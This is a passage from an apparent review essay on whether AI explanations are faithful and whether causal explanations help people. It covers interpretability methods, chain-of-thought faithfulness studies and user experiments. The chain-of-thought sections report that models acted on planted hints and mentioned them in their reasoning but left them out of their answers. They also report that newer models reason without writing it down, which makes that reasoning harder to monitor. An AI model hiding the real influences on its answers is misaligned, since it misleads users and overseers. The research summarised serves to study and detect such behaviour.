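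Defenders can also point out that the theorem proves only that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues scored their learned mappings on examples held back from training, which weakens this argument.

Even linear mappings can produce false explanations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe cases where a mapping joins two unrelated things, a pattern in the activations that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. A toy version of the hospital network shows how. Suppose it stores severity as +3 or −3 and the ward as +1 or −1, and recommends the drug whenever the ward number is positive. It never uses the severity number. An analyst defines a "severity signal" as the sum of the two, and copies it from one patient to another by adding half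 the difference to each number:

- mild patient, general ward: −3 and −1, sum −4, no drug
- severe patient, general ward: +3 and −1, sum +2, no drug
- mild patient with the severe patient's signal: 0 and +2, sum +2, drug

In every swap between a severe patient and a mild one, whatever their wards, the advice appears to follow severity, so a false explanation gets a perfect score on these swaps. The swaps work only because the mapping changes the ward number along with the severity number.

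Changing the severity field in the patient's record would reveal the mistake, because the advice would stay the same. This test is harder when the input is a sentence or a scan, because people often can't change one property without changing others. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such spurious features in two-digit addition and in choosing verb forms such as "is" and "are". They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. A failed swap is therefore strong evidence against an explanation, while a successful one needs support from other tests.

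### Stated reasons and actual influences

Most people who use an AI ask a language model to explain its answer and never see a causal diagram of the model. The model's written explanation is faithful if the factors it names affected the answer and it leaves out none that mattered.

Researchers test stated reasons by planting a factor whose influence they can measure. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, does this as follows:

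1. Choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly.
2. Ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its written reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

Asking each question with and without the hint is a but-for test of the hint's influence. If the hint changes 200 of 1,000 answers and the reasoning mentions that influence in 80 of them, the score is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The other 800 answers don't count because the hint didn't change them. A model could easily guess the hinted answer from four options, but it is unlikely to do so on an open-ended question.

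Many current models write out their reasoning at length before answering, and users may read only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, and checked both the reasoning and the answer for mentions of the hint.

| | In the answer | Not in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Not in the reasoning | 0.5% | 11.8% |

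A reader would find the hint in about a third of these cases by reading only the answers, and in almost nine out of ten by also reading the reasoning. If mentions in the two places were unrelated, about 4% of the cases should have mentioned the hint only in the answer, eight times as many as did. The models therefore tended systematically to mention the hint in their reasoning but leave it out of their answers. However, the study searched for keywords, and a passage can mention a hint without giving it as the reason for the answer.

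*Lie to Me* (2026) found even wider gaps in some models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning passages and in none of its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. But such percentages depend heavily on how the passages are judged. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% when a language model judged them and 82.6% under a method based partly on matching text patterns. The difference was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that appealed to somebody's opinion.

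In every family of models, hints that applied social pressure led to less faithful reasoning than hints that involved breaking rules. This is a problem for teamwork because colleagues often tell each other what they think. If a doctor mentions that she suspects pneumonia and then asks for a diagnosis, her remark may act as a hint. The model might repeat her opinion but list symptoms as its reasons, and she would mistake its answer for a second opinion.

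A model that passes these tests by always mentioning planted hints may still misreport the ordinary factors behind its answers, such as which of six symptoms decided a diagnosis. Researchers can vary the symptoms one at a time, as with the ward code, but only if they have some idea of what to vary.

Written reasoning may also become less informative as models improve. Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that doesn't need to write out its reasoning can leave readers uninformed without writing anything false, so the figures from early 2026 may overstate how much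 later models' written reasoning reveals.

### Turning activity into text

If a model doesn't write down what influenced it, researchers can try to read its activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to do this with two more copies of the model. One copy receives an activation and describes it in words. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Researchers can't check the description directly because they don't know what the activation encodes, as Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains.

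The usual score is

1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

and the tools reach 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions thus preserve most of the variation in the activations, but a high score doesn't make every statement in them true. For a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king whom the text never mentions. The wrong king may still help the reconstruction, since he points to the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that descriptions with false details are typically right about the theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring words.

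The researchers also tested a description causally. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, and the tool's description of the model's activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and turned both versions back into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped ending the rhyme with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The description therefore reflected something that influenced the next line, although the steering succeeded only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd.

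The tool has been most convincing as a source of leads. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the tool's descriptions suggested that the model kept representing the user's first language as Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found messages translated into English but paired with untranslated replies, so they could confirm the explanation without relying on the tool.

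Anthropic's team long aimed to explain a network completely, by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they interact. Lindsey writes that this has proven difficult, and that the team now favours work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Methods that inspect activations directly, including those that turn them into text, can help catch problems that people would miss by reading a model's output, but he doesn't consider them reliable enough yet to be the main safeguard. A year earlier, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

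*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in very large models. A famous neuron in an early image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which many researchers took as a sign that networks pack unrelated ideas together. Cammarata thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center disagrees sharply, and estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the leading models work (Newsroom America, 2026, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*).

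If Cammarata is right, faithful explanations will be easier to find, but somebody will still have to work out which of the many readable neurons determined a particular decision. People can, however, test one explanation without understanding the whole network. For example, the analyst refuted the severity rule by changing a single field.

### Systems built on explicit knowledge

Some developers try to avoid the problem by having an AI reason with facts and rules that people can read, as in MYCIN and newer systems such as OntoAgent and HARMONIC. A record of the rules the system applied is then a faithful account of its reasoning, but a neural network often supplies the facts it reasons from.

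Suppose a rule-based adviser recommends the drug for severe patients, and a neural network decides from a scan whether a patient is severe. The record correctly shows that the adviser recommended the drug because the patient was severe. But if the acute ward has its own scanner, the network may have learned to recognise that scanner's images instead of the disease. The adviser is then relying on the ward again, and the record of its rules doesn't show this.

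CHAI describes a network that detected brain cancer from the patient's eyeball, so this can happen with real scans. CHAI calls it a common flaw in AI for brain imaging, and it led developers to remove features such as eyes and skulls from the images before training. Developers can only remove the irrelevant features they know about.

Explicit reasoning still makes the problem smaller, because the perception network only has to describe the patient, and a doctor can check that description at the bedside. If she finds that a patient marked "severe" is only mildly ill, she knows that the perception network failed. If a single network turned records into recommendations, she would see only a recommendation she disagreed with.

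The language model that puts the record into plain English needs a separate check, because it may leave out a reason or add a plausible one that the system didn't use. If the adviser relied on severity and kidney function but the message to the doctor mentions severity and age, the doctor will look into age instead of kidney function. Developers can catch such errors by comparing each message with the record before sending it. They can't do this when a language model both makes the decision and explains it, because there is no separate record of the reasoning.

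## Do causal explanations help people understand an AI?

A faithful account of an AI's reasoning helps a doctor only if she can follow it and use it to predict what the AI will recommend for her next patient. Advocates of causal models assume she will be able to do both, because people already think in terms of cause and effect. Psychologists can test this with task prediction. They show people some of an AI's decisions, explain those decisions to some groups but not others, and then ask everyone to predict what the AI will do in new cases.

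Asking people whether they understand would be quicker, but their answers are unreliable. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, locks and helicopters. The ratings tended to be high, but they fell after people tried to explain step by step how a device works, and fell further after people faced a question such as how to pick a lock. Cadario and colleagues found in 2021 that trying to explain how an AI spots a possible skin cancer is less likely to show people the gaps in their knowledge than trying to explain how a doctor does it.

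### Explaining the moves of a game player

The best-known test of explanations drawn from a causal model uses StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build a base and an army and try to destroy their opponent's. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to play it by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by rewards. The agent learned which moves earn rewards without building an explicit model of the game, so the researchers built a causal model alongside it, which they call an action influence model.

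The researchers drew the graph by hand. It has nine variables, including the numbers of supply depots, barracks, soldiers and destroyed enemy units. The agent can build a depot, build barracks, train soldiers or attack. Each arrow is tied to an action, because depots and barracks affect the number of soldiers only when the agent trains some. A variable therefore has a separate equation for each action that can change it, instead of the usual single equation. The program estimated these equations from records of play while the agent was still learning. When a record showed the agent building a depot, for instance, the program updated only the equation for how that action affects the number of depots.

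The program answers a "why" question by following the arrows from the action to the variables that earn rewards. For example, depots affect the number of soldiers, and soldiers destroy enemy units and buildings. To keep the answer short, the program reports only the beginning and end of this chain. Answering a "why not" question takes more work. Suppose an agent with 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers builds another depot, and a viewer asks why it did not build barracks.

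1. The program traces the chain from building a depot to the agent's goals.
2. It traces the chain from building barracks to the same goals.
3. It uses the equations to work out a situation in which barracks would have been the better choice. This turns out to be the same situation with 3 depots.
4. It keeps only the difference, which is 1 depot against 3.

The viewer then reads that the agent built a depot to have more depots, because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. A diagram of the relevant part of the graph accompanies the sentence. A newcomer to the game might still wonder how depots help destroy anything. Depots raise the number of soldiers a player can have, but the sentence leaves out this middle step in the causal chain.

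The equations describe how the game responds to the agent's actions, not how the agent chooses them, so the explanation is true of the agent only if the agent acts as though it were pursuing those effects. Madumal and colleagues tested this by using the equations to predict the agent's moves, assuming it would act on whichever variable differed most from its predicted value. This rule predicted the agent's action correctly 94.7% of the time in StarCraft, but only about 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker.

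### What the viewers could predict

Madumal and colleagues then recruited 120 people online and divided them evenly into four groups. The first group only watched video of the agent playing. The second also read explanations naming a variable the agent's action was likely to increase. The third got the causal explanations, and the fourth got a more detailed version whose diagram broke the actions down further. Participants watched five short clips and could ask about the agent's moves. They then saw eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next, earning 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

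| Explanation | Mean score (out of 16) | Correct predictions (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.45 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.05 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 | 4.47 |
| None | 8.53 | 4.24 |

The last column comes from a second analysis in which "I don't know" earned nothing. Under the original rules, someone who gave that answer every time would have scored 8, and people who saw only the video scored only slightly higher. People given causal explanations correctly predicted about 1.2 more moves out of eight than the video-only group. If explanations made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 6 times in 1,000 (p = 0.006). With 30 people per group, the benefit could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of a move to two moves.

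The causal group also did better than the group that read about relevant variables (p = 0.034). This comparison is more informative because both groups had sentences and diagrams to study. But the causal explanations also mentioned the agent's goal and compared its move with an alternative, so we can't tell which of these features helped. The detailed causal explanations were not significantly better than video alone (p = 0.097). Showing people more of the causal model did not improve their understanding, although the two causal groups did not differ significantly from each other.

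Madumal and colleagues also expected that people who understood the agent better would trust it more. They asked participants how confident they were in the agent and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it, and found no statistically significant differences between the groups. The paper's abstract nevertheless gives the impression that trust improved, because it lists understanding, satisfaction and trust and then states that the causal explanations "perform better on these measures". Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the agent, or that it may not be a trustworthy player. If it played badly, people who understood it had no reason to trust it more, and the lack of a significant difference in trust was a good result.

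### Trust without prediction

A smaller experiment found the opposite pattern. CAMEL (Causal Models to Explain Learning) is an explanation system that Charles River Analytics and its university partners developed with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019) tested it with 22 people using a program that detects pedestrians in images. The explanations increased participants' trust in the program and their acceptance of it, but participants did not predict its output any more accurately.

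This is the more worrying outcome, because people became more willing to rely on a system whose behavior they could predict no better than before. But 22 people are too few to rule out a moderate improvement in prediction.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a later CAMEL study that gave people a reason to learn the AI's weaknesses. Participants defended a base in StarCraft II with two squads of soldiers, and could either control both squads or hand one to an AI that was good in some situations and bad in others. They played alone, then with the AI, and then with the AI again after studying explanations of its moves. After studying them, participants better understood when the AI would do well or badly, and their scores improved. Practice might have contributed, but Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement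 without explanations. Of the studies discussed here, this one comes closest to confirming the fourth premise, that people who grasp causal explanations can foresee where an AI will go wrong.

The team needed two attempts because their first StarCraft scenario required an AI with so many tactics that nobody could have learned its habits in the hour available. They concluded that designers have to match the complexity of the AI, the time people have and the amount of explanation to one another.

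In both the StarCraft experiments and CAMEL, the causal model was separate from the AI it explained. *Outcome-Explorer* (2021) describes an interface where the causal graph on screen is also the model that makes the predictions. Participants started from an ideal house and had to lower its predicted price to fit a budget, changing the house as little as possible. They did this once with the graph and once with SHAP scores for each input.

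Some changes in this task have no effect, like turning the gas grill's knob after somebody has set the flame directly. The graph shows that the connection is broken, while SHAP gives the variable a score of zero. People using SHAP still made an average of 5.7 changes to variables that could not affect the price, compared with 3.0 for people using the graph. Some SHAP users saw the zero and guessed that the variable might matter later or might work indirectly through other variables.

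Participants also rated their understanding higher with the graph, at 6.1 out of 7 compared with 4.3. But they did not finish significantly faster or make significantly fewer changes overall, because they used the effort they saved to experiment with the variables that did matter. Their trust did not increase either. Several mentioned bad experiences with other automated systems, and an hour with the graph was unlikely to overcome the effect of those experiences.

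### "Because" and "if"

Some psychologists use "causal explanation" for something much smaller than an explanation from a causal model. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict the decisions of an app that judges whether somebody is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It uses five facts: how much the person drank and over how long, their weight, their gender, and whether their stomach was full. Participants guessed the answer in 40 practice cases. After each guess they saw the app's decision, with one of three kinds of sentence:

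- causal: John is over the limit because he drank 4 units
- counterfactual: John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 4
- control: John is over the limit

They then judged 40 new cases without any feedback, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

| | Causal | Counterfactual | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.6% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction | 22.79 | 27.83 | 25.86 |
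| Trust | 20.21 | 26.15 | 23.12 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, which got no explanation, but the gain was fewer than four extra correct answers in 80. Guessing would give 50%. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of either other group. The causal group was less satisfied and less trusting than the counterfactual group. Its ratings were also lower than the control group's, though that difference could be due to chance.

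This result is compatible with the StarCraft result, because the two studies used different kinds of causal explanation. Madumal and colleagues' explanations used a graph to connect an action to a goal, whereas these causal sentences each give one fact about John, with no graph, equation or mention of how the five facts combine. If John is over the limit because he drank 4 units, his threshold is somewhere below 4. The counterfactual is more informative because it places the threshold between 3 and 4. A causal model of the app could produce either sentence, so the experiment compares two ways of reporting a little of what such a model contains. People did slightly better with the more informative one.

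The experiment also cannot rule out a small benefit from the causal sentences. Accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher with them than in the control. To detect a true difference of that size reliably, researchers would need about 200 people in each group, and this study had 43.

A reader who understands the explanation for one driver may still be unable to apply it to the next. Byrne showed in 1989 how easily people withhold a conclusion. Most people who are told that a lightning storm means a forest fire, and that there was a storm, infer that there was a fire. Far fewer infer it if they also read that a fire occurs when there are dry leaves on the forest floor, because they can now imagine a storm without dry leaves. Similarly, someone who reads that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units may remember that food matters, and so hesitate about a woman who drank 4 units with dinner.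 The hesitation is justified, but the explanation doesn't give the reader enough information to decide whether the woman is over the limit.

In *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, Celar and Byrne (2023) repeated the comparison with 177 new participants, who rated each explanation as they read it. Participants again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal sentences, but again predicted the app's decisions no better with counterfactuals. Celar and Byrne theorize that a counterfactual makes people think of two possibilities at once, what happened and what might have happened, whereas "because" makes them think only of what happened. That would make counterfactuals feel richer.

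In a second experiment, 173 people imagined that the facts were about themselves and decided whether they would drive. This time counterfactuals brought their decisions closer to the app's on average, though they worked better in only eight of the sixteen cases and causal sentences worked better in six. People did better with whichever sentence mentioned the bad outcome, being over the limit, perhaps because a warning held their attention more than "if" or "because" did.

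### What people already believe

Celar and Byrne also gave some participants the same cases with different labels. The app now classified chemicals as safe or unsafe to handle, with units of alcohol relabeled as pH and a full or empty stomach as one of two technical ratings. The numbers and logic stayed the same, so the explanations were as informative as before. People correctly predicted 66% of the decisions about drivers but only 56% of those about chemicals. Familiarity with alcohol thus improved accuracy by ten percentage points, about twice as much as the best explanation had in Warren and colleagues' study.

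Much of what looks like understanding an AI may therefore be knowledge of the world, which helps only when the AI's decisions match it. Celar and Byrne tested this by reversing all the app's decisions and explanations for another 184 people, so that drinking less put a driver over the limit. Participants judged the explanations for drivers much less helpful than those for chemicals, which suggests that they noticed something was wrong. Yet after sixteen such cases, they correctly predicted only 42% of the app's decisions about new drivers. They mostly expected the right answer, although the app had always given the wrong one. They had no beliefs about the chemicals to mislead them, but they still predicted only 52% of those decisions correctly, close to guessing.

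Celar and Byrne acknowledge that an app that is always wrong is an extreme case. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that people who read a faulty explanation will foresee the faulty decisions that follow. They may reject the explanation and keep trusting their own idea of how the AI works. Druce and colleagues found the same problem in people who had played StarCraft for 50 to 100 hours. These players already had firm expectations about how a game AI behaves, which were often wrong and hard to change.

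Prior beliefs can also make people reject a true explanation. When people know of two possible causes, they tend to play down one of them, although both may have contributed. For example, if an AI predicts poor grass growth because of weeds, a farmer who knows her soil is bad might dismiss that reason, even if weeds did determine the prediction.

Pearl may well be right that people naturally think in terms of cause and effect, but they can still misidentify causes. The psychologists Thorstad and Wolff had an accomplice ride in a lift with people on their way to an experiment. Each time the doors began to close, he spread his hands and they opened again, because a second accomplice outside was pressing the button. Most passengers' accounts suggested that the man in the lift had opened the doors, although they were less sure once they had thought about it. An AI's explanation has to compete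 with the causes its users have already inferred.

### Feeling informed

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared seven kinds of explanation with no explanation in a study of 286 people. Participants read short stories about imaginary people and answered multiple-choice questions with advice from a virtual agent, which was right about 70% of the time. The counterfactual explanations named the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for that answer to be the best one. Participants rated the agent's reasoning as significantly clearer with these explanations than with none (177 points versus 158 on a 30-question survey). But no kind of explanation significantly affected participants' trust, how many questions they answered correctly, or how often they took the agent's advice.

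People who found the agent easier to understand tended to trust it more, with a correlation of 0.56. How clear they found it correlated only weakly, at 0.15, with how many questions they answered correctly. Neither correlation shows causation, since someone who already likes the agent may rate its explanations generously.

The experiment is a poor test of causal models, though, because the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves rather than deriving them from an AI's reasoning. They also told participants that a different agent was advising them each time, so nobody could use one explanation to predict the same agent's next answer.

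*Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems by using a real prediction program and testing understanding in several ways. Its 236 participants estimated Dutch house prices. One group saw ordinary counterfactuals, for example that the AI's estimate would have been 50,000 euros lower if the house had 100 square metres of living space. A second group saw counterfactuals with intervals, such as 95 to 105 square metres. A third saw SHAP scores, and a fourth saw no explanation.

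Ordinary counterfactuals did not significantly improve anything, so the study did not reproduce the benefits that some earlier studies had found. People who saw intervals estimated the true prices better than people without explanations, and later chose more often to let the AI make the estimate. Röber and colleagues call interval explanations clearly superior. However, intervals were significantly better only than the control group, not than ordinary counterfactuals, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold in the same test (p = 0.079).

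It is also doubtful that seeing intervals helped people understand the AI better. They did well while the AI's estimate was on the screen, when moving closer to it would usually have improved their answers. To test whether participants had learned how the AI works, the researchers hid its estimate and asked them to predict it, and no group did better than the others. Intervals may have made people more willing to follow the AI, which was useful because this AI was fairly good, but would be harmful with a bad one.

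These tasks are much simpler than most real uses of AI. The alcohol app has five inputs and the house-price program has ten, while a hospital system may have thousands. *Outcome-Explorer* limits its graphs to about seven variables and leaves open how much complexity non-experts can handle. Most participants were also paid recruits who spent less than an hour with a program they would never use again. A doctor has more reason and more time to learn how an AI behaves, so these experiments may underestimate how much explanations would help her. They may also overestimate it, because she would have far more to learn about her AI.

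### Explaining by purpose

People often mention purpose when they explain behaviour. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025) showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a particular car did. Depending on the prompt, participants explained why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, how its surroundings had influenced it, or what changes would have made it act differently. In one scene, a car turned right and stopped at a crossing. One highly rated explanation was that it stopped to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe.

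Another 382 people rated the explanations. They liked the counterfactual answers slightly less than the other two kinds, unlike participants in the alcohol app studies. They gave higher ratings to explanations that seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions more, whatever the original prompt. Mention of purpose was also the best predictor of whether raters thought an explanation would help them judge when to trust the car. Telling the people who wrote the explanations that the car drove itself made no difference. Even when Gyevnar and colleagues asked only for a description of what the car did, 38% of the answers referred to the car's purposes.

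People's preferences may have differed because a car that waits for pedestrians seems to have a goal, while an app that applies a formula to units of alcohol doesn't. A causal model can provide both kinds of explanation. The counterfactual prompt asked people to change the car's surroundings, for example by removing the pedestrians. A program could instead change the car's action and calculate that the car would have hit the pedestrians if it had driven on, so it stopped to avoid hitting them. The action influence model uses the same idea when it follows the arrows from a supply depot to the destruction of the enemy.

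*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) followed up the StarCraft study by using people's own explanations to improve the method. Thirty people wrote 240 explanations of the agent's behaviour, and most often referred to something it would do later. For example, they would say the agent built a depot so that it could then train soldiers. The original method left out these later actions, so the researchers added the agent's expected next action to the explanations. They tested the new version on 90 people in three scenarios, and it did better than two alternatives.

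An explanation that attributes a purpose to an AI can be very convincing even when the AI has no such purpose. Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent seemed to play cleverly, heading towards an enemy and turning into a side street at the last moment. The researchers wanted their explanation software to report that the agent had turned to avoid the enemy and would otherwise have gone straight on. They could not get sensible explanations from the software, and for a long time they looked for the fault there.

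Druce and colleagues eventually changed the game by removing some or all of the enemies, marking parts of the board as already covered, and moving the player to other places. The agent's score collapsed every time, even with no enemies left to avoid. It had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met and had no general rule for dodging anything. The researchers compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script requires it, and who can't tell us what he would have done in a different scene. A viewer told that the agent turned to avoid the enemy would probably have found that explanation satisfying and might have predicted the agent's next turn in an ordinary game, but she would have been wrong about what it would do when the enemy was gone.

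## Do people decide better when given causal information?

In experiments, people given causal information before a decision often chose worse than people given none, although correct causal information ought to help if people naturally think in terms of cause and effect. This matters for AI because people who work with an AI usually have to make decisions as well as predict its behaviour. A doctor has to choose a treatment, for example, and a manager has to set a budget. An AI can try to help them by explaining the problem instead of itself, such as by showing the doctor a causal graph of what affects a patient's recovery.

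### Weight, diabetes and savings

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments. In the first, 1,718 people read about Jane, who is starting college and doesn't want to gain weight, and recommended one of four things: a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding her friends or watching less television. A third got only the question. Another third also got a small causal diagram of what affects body weight, with plus or minus signs on the arrows, and the rest got the question with the same information as text.

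The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it affects weight most directly. Of the people with no extra information, 88.8% chose it, compared with 82.7% of those who read the text and 80.1% of those who saw the diagram. More people recommended the weekly walk when they saw the diagram, and the share who told Jane to avoid her friends rose from 0.9% to 4.4%. The diagram showed her social life indirectly affecting her weight.

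Zheng and colleagues suspected that people did worse because they already had beliefs about weight, so they next asked about type 2 diabetes, which most people have never had to manage. In the question, Bob has the disease and wants to avoid insulin injections, but his friends are meeting at a fast-food restaurant. The best suggestion is to order a chicken salad and ask his friends to go for a bike ride, because it combines diet and exercise. The third experiment repeated both questions with new participants. The fourth asked how Alan could lower his risk of diabetes and how James could make his savings safer as he approaches retirement.

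| Question | People | Correct with no information | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jane's weight | 1,718 | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Jane's weight, repeated | 567 | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Bob's dinner | 559 without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Bob's dinner | 23 with type 2 diabetes | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| Bob's dinner, repeated | 320 without diabetes | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Alan's risk | 503 without diabetes | 68.9% | 74.7% |
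| Alan's risk | 19 with type 2 diabetes | 100% | 33.3% |
| James's savings | 575 | 70.3% | 58.0% (diagram or text) |

Confidence moved in the same direction as accuracy. With a diagram, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on Jane's question and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on Bob's.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that causal information helps people who are new to a topic and hinders people who have experience of it. Causal information lowered accuracy on Jane's question and raised it on Bob's, each in two large samples. But the evidence that experience explains these opposite effects is much weaker. Among people with diabetes, eight of the 13 who had no diagram answered Bob's question correctly, compared with five of the ten who had one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Alan's question, all seven people with diabetes who got no information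 were right, compared with five of the 12 who got a diagram or text. That difference is statistically significant, but it comes from only 19 people. On James's question, causal information lowered accuracy whether or not people had experience of retirement planning.

The participants could read the diagrams. The fourth experiment included three questions on invented topics: switches that speed up a conveyor belt, robots that make music when they see certain colours, and aliens that plant thoughts in each other's minds. People with a diagram got 81.0% of these right, compared with 65.2% of the questions about Alan and James. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because the real-world questions could have been harder. Familiarity had helped participants in Celar and Byrne's study of an alcohol app, but they only had to predict the app's decisions, and the app agreed with what they already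 knew.

### Thinking you know

In later experiments, Kleinberg and Marsh, in *Tell me something I don’t know*, changed how much people thought they knew. They asked more than 260 people five questions about preventing and managing diabetes. Beforehand, some participants had to explain step by step how people develop the disease and how treatment and habits control it. As with the zips and locks in Rozenblit and Keil's study, this lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The others only listed characteristics of the disease. A second experiment used a quiz of 24 true-or-false questions instead. The results for people without diabetes were:

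| Task before the decisions | Correct with no information | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Listing characteristics | 74.8% | 60.1% |
| Explaining step by step | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| No quiz | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Quiz | 72.7% | 71.8% |

After an exercise made people face the gaps in their knowledge, the diagram no longer harmed their decisions, but it didn't improve them either. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that people may have used the diagram to fill the gaps, which takes effort. Or the exercise may have convinced them that they could answer without the diagram, so they ignored it.

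These results make it harder to attribute lower accuracy with a diagram to experience, because the people in this table did not have diabetes. A diagram had helped similar people with Bob's question, but here it lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points among those who had neither explained the disease nor taken the quiz. Among the roughly 100 participants who did have diabetes, the diagram made no significant difference.

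Zheng and colleagues could reply that people can feel knowledgeable about a disease they have never had. Korshakova and Kleinberg's *Understanding the Impact of Metacognitive Ability on Decision-Making with Causal Diagrams* supports this reply. It found that people who knew more about diabetes made better decisions about managing it, while people who thought they knew more made worse ones. But the diagrams used by Zheng and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Marsh also differed. Zheng and colleagues deliberately kept Bob's diagram simple and used it for a single question. Kleinberg and Marsh used two diagrams of up to six factors for five questions, so each diagram contained causes irrelevant to the choice at hand.

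### Showing only what the decision needs

Kleinberg and Marsh, in *It's Complicated*, compared large and small diagrams. They asked 263 people how somebody in a short story could best manage their weight. One group saw a large diagram based on a British government map of the causes of obesity, another saw small diagrams of only the few variables relevant to each question, and a third saw no diagram. The large diagram made no difference (68.1% correct, compared with 68.3% for no diagram), but the small ones raised accuracy to 84.1%. In a second experiment, highlighting the relevant part of the large diagram in orange raised accuracy from 61.5% to 75.7%.

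*Causal information changes how we reason* (Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues, 2025) reports that work from 2023 found the same pattern in other everyday choices, such as buying a house. Narrowly targeted information improved decisions, and extra information made them worse. This is likely because each additional cause in a diagram suggests another action, and people can't easily tell which causes matter for their decision.

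The small diagrams showed only the causes that led to the correct answer, an advantage that an AI may not be able to reproduce. Müller (2026), in *Treating symptoms or root causes*, objects that participants in such studies basically had to search the diagram for the variable that matched one of the options. To draw such a diagram, an AI would already need the correct answer, which it could simply recommend. The diagram would still give the person a reason for the recommendation, but these experiments don't show that it would help them judge whether the recommendation was right.

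Choosing what to show can also steer people. Kleinberg and Marsh included a question about Daniel, who is overweight and likes to watch television and cook at weekends. His options included adding vegetables to his recipes and skipping the commercials. The small diagram showed that food advertising affects diet, and diet affects weight.

| | Chose vegetables | Chose skipping commercials |
|---|---|---|
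| No diagram | 96.4% | 1.2% |
| Large diagram | 84.6% | 12.1% |
| Small diagram | 44.3% | 54.5% |

Both diagrams contained the same chain of causes, but over half the people who saw it on its own chose to act at the beginning of the chain. Acting later in the chain may work better. Suppose skipping commercials improves Daniel's diet half the time, and a better diet lowers his weight 60% of the time. If commercials affect his weight only through his diet, skipping them works 30% of the time, while improving his diet directly works 60% of the time. An AI could therefore lead a user to a worse choice by showing a diagram in which every arrow is correct.

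### Mixing old beliefs with new information

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues asked 337 people to make four decisions and write down their reasons, to find out why general causal information leads people to make worse decisions. Two were the earlier questions about Jane's weight and James's savings, and two were about diabetes. For each decision, participants got causal information as a diagram, as text, or not at all. They chose correctly 61.6% of the time with no causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. Both formats were significantly worse than no causal information, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

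In their written reasons, people went well beyond the information they received. They considered side effects, what the person in the story would enjoy, and how hard each option would be to carry out. One participant wrote that a healthy diet "is the hardest thing to do", while another called it "one of the easier options". A third reasoned that a wide range of investments would be riskier because they would be harder to keep track of.

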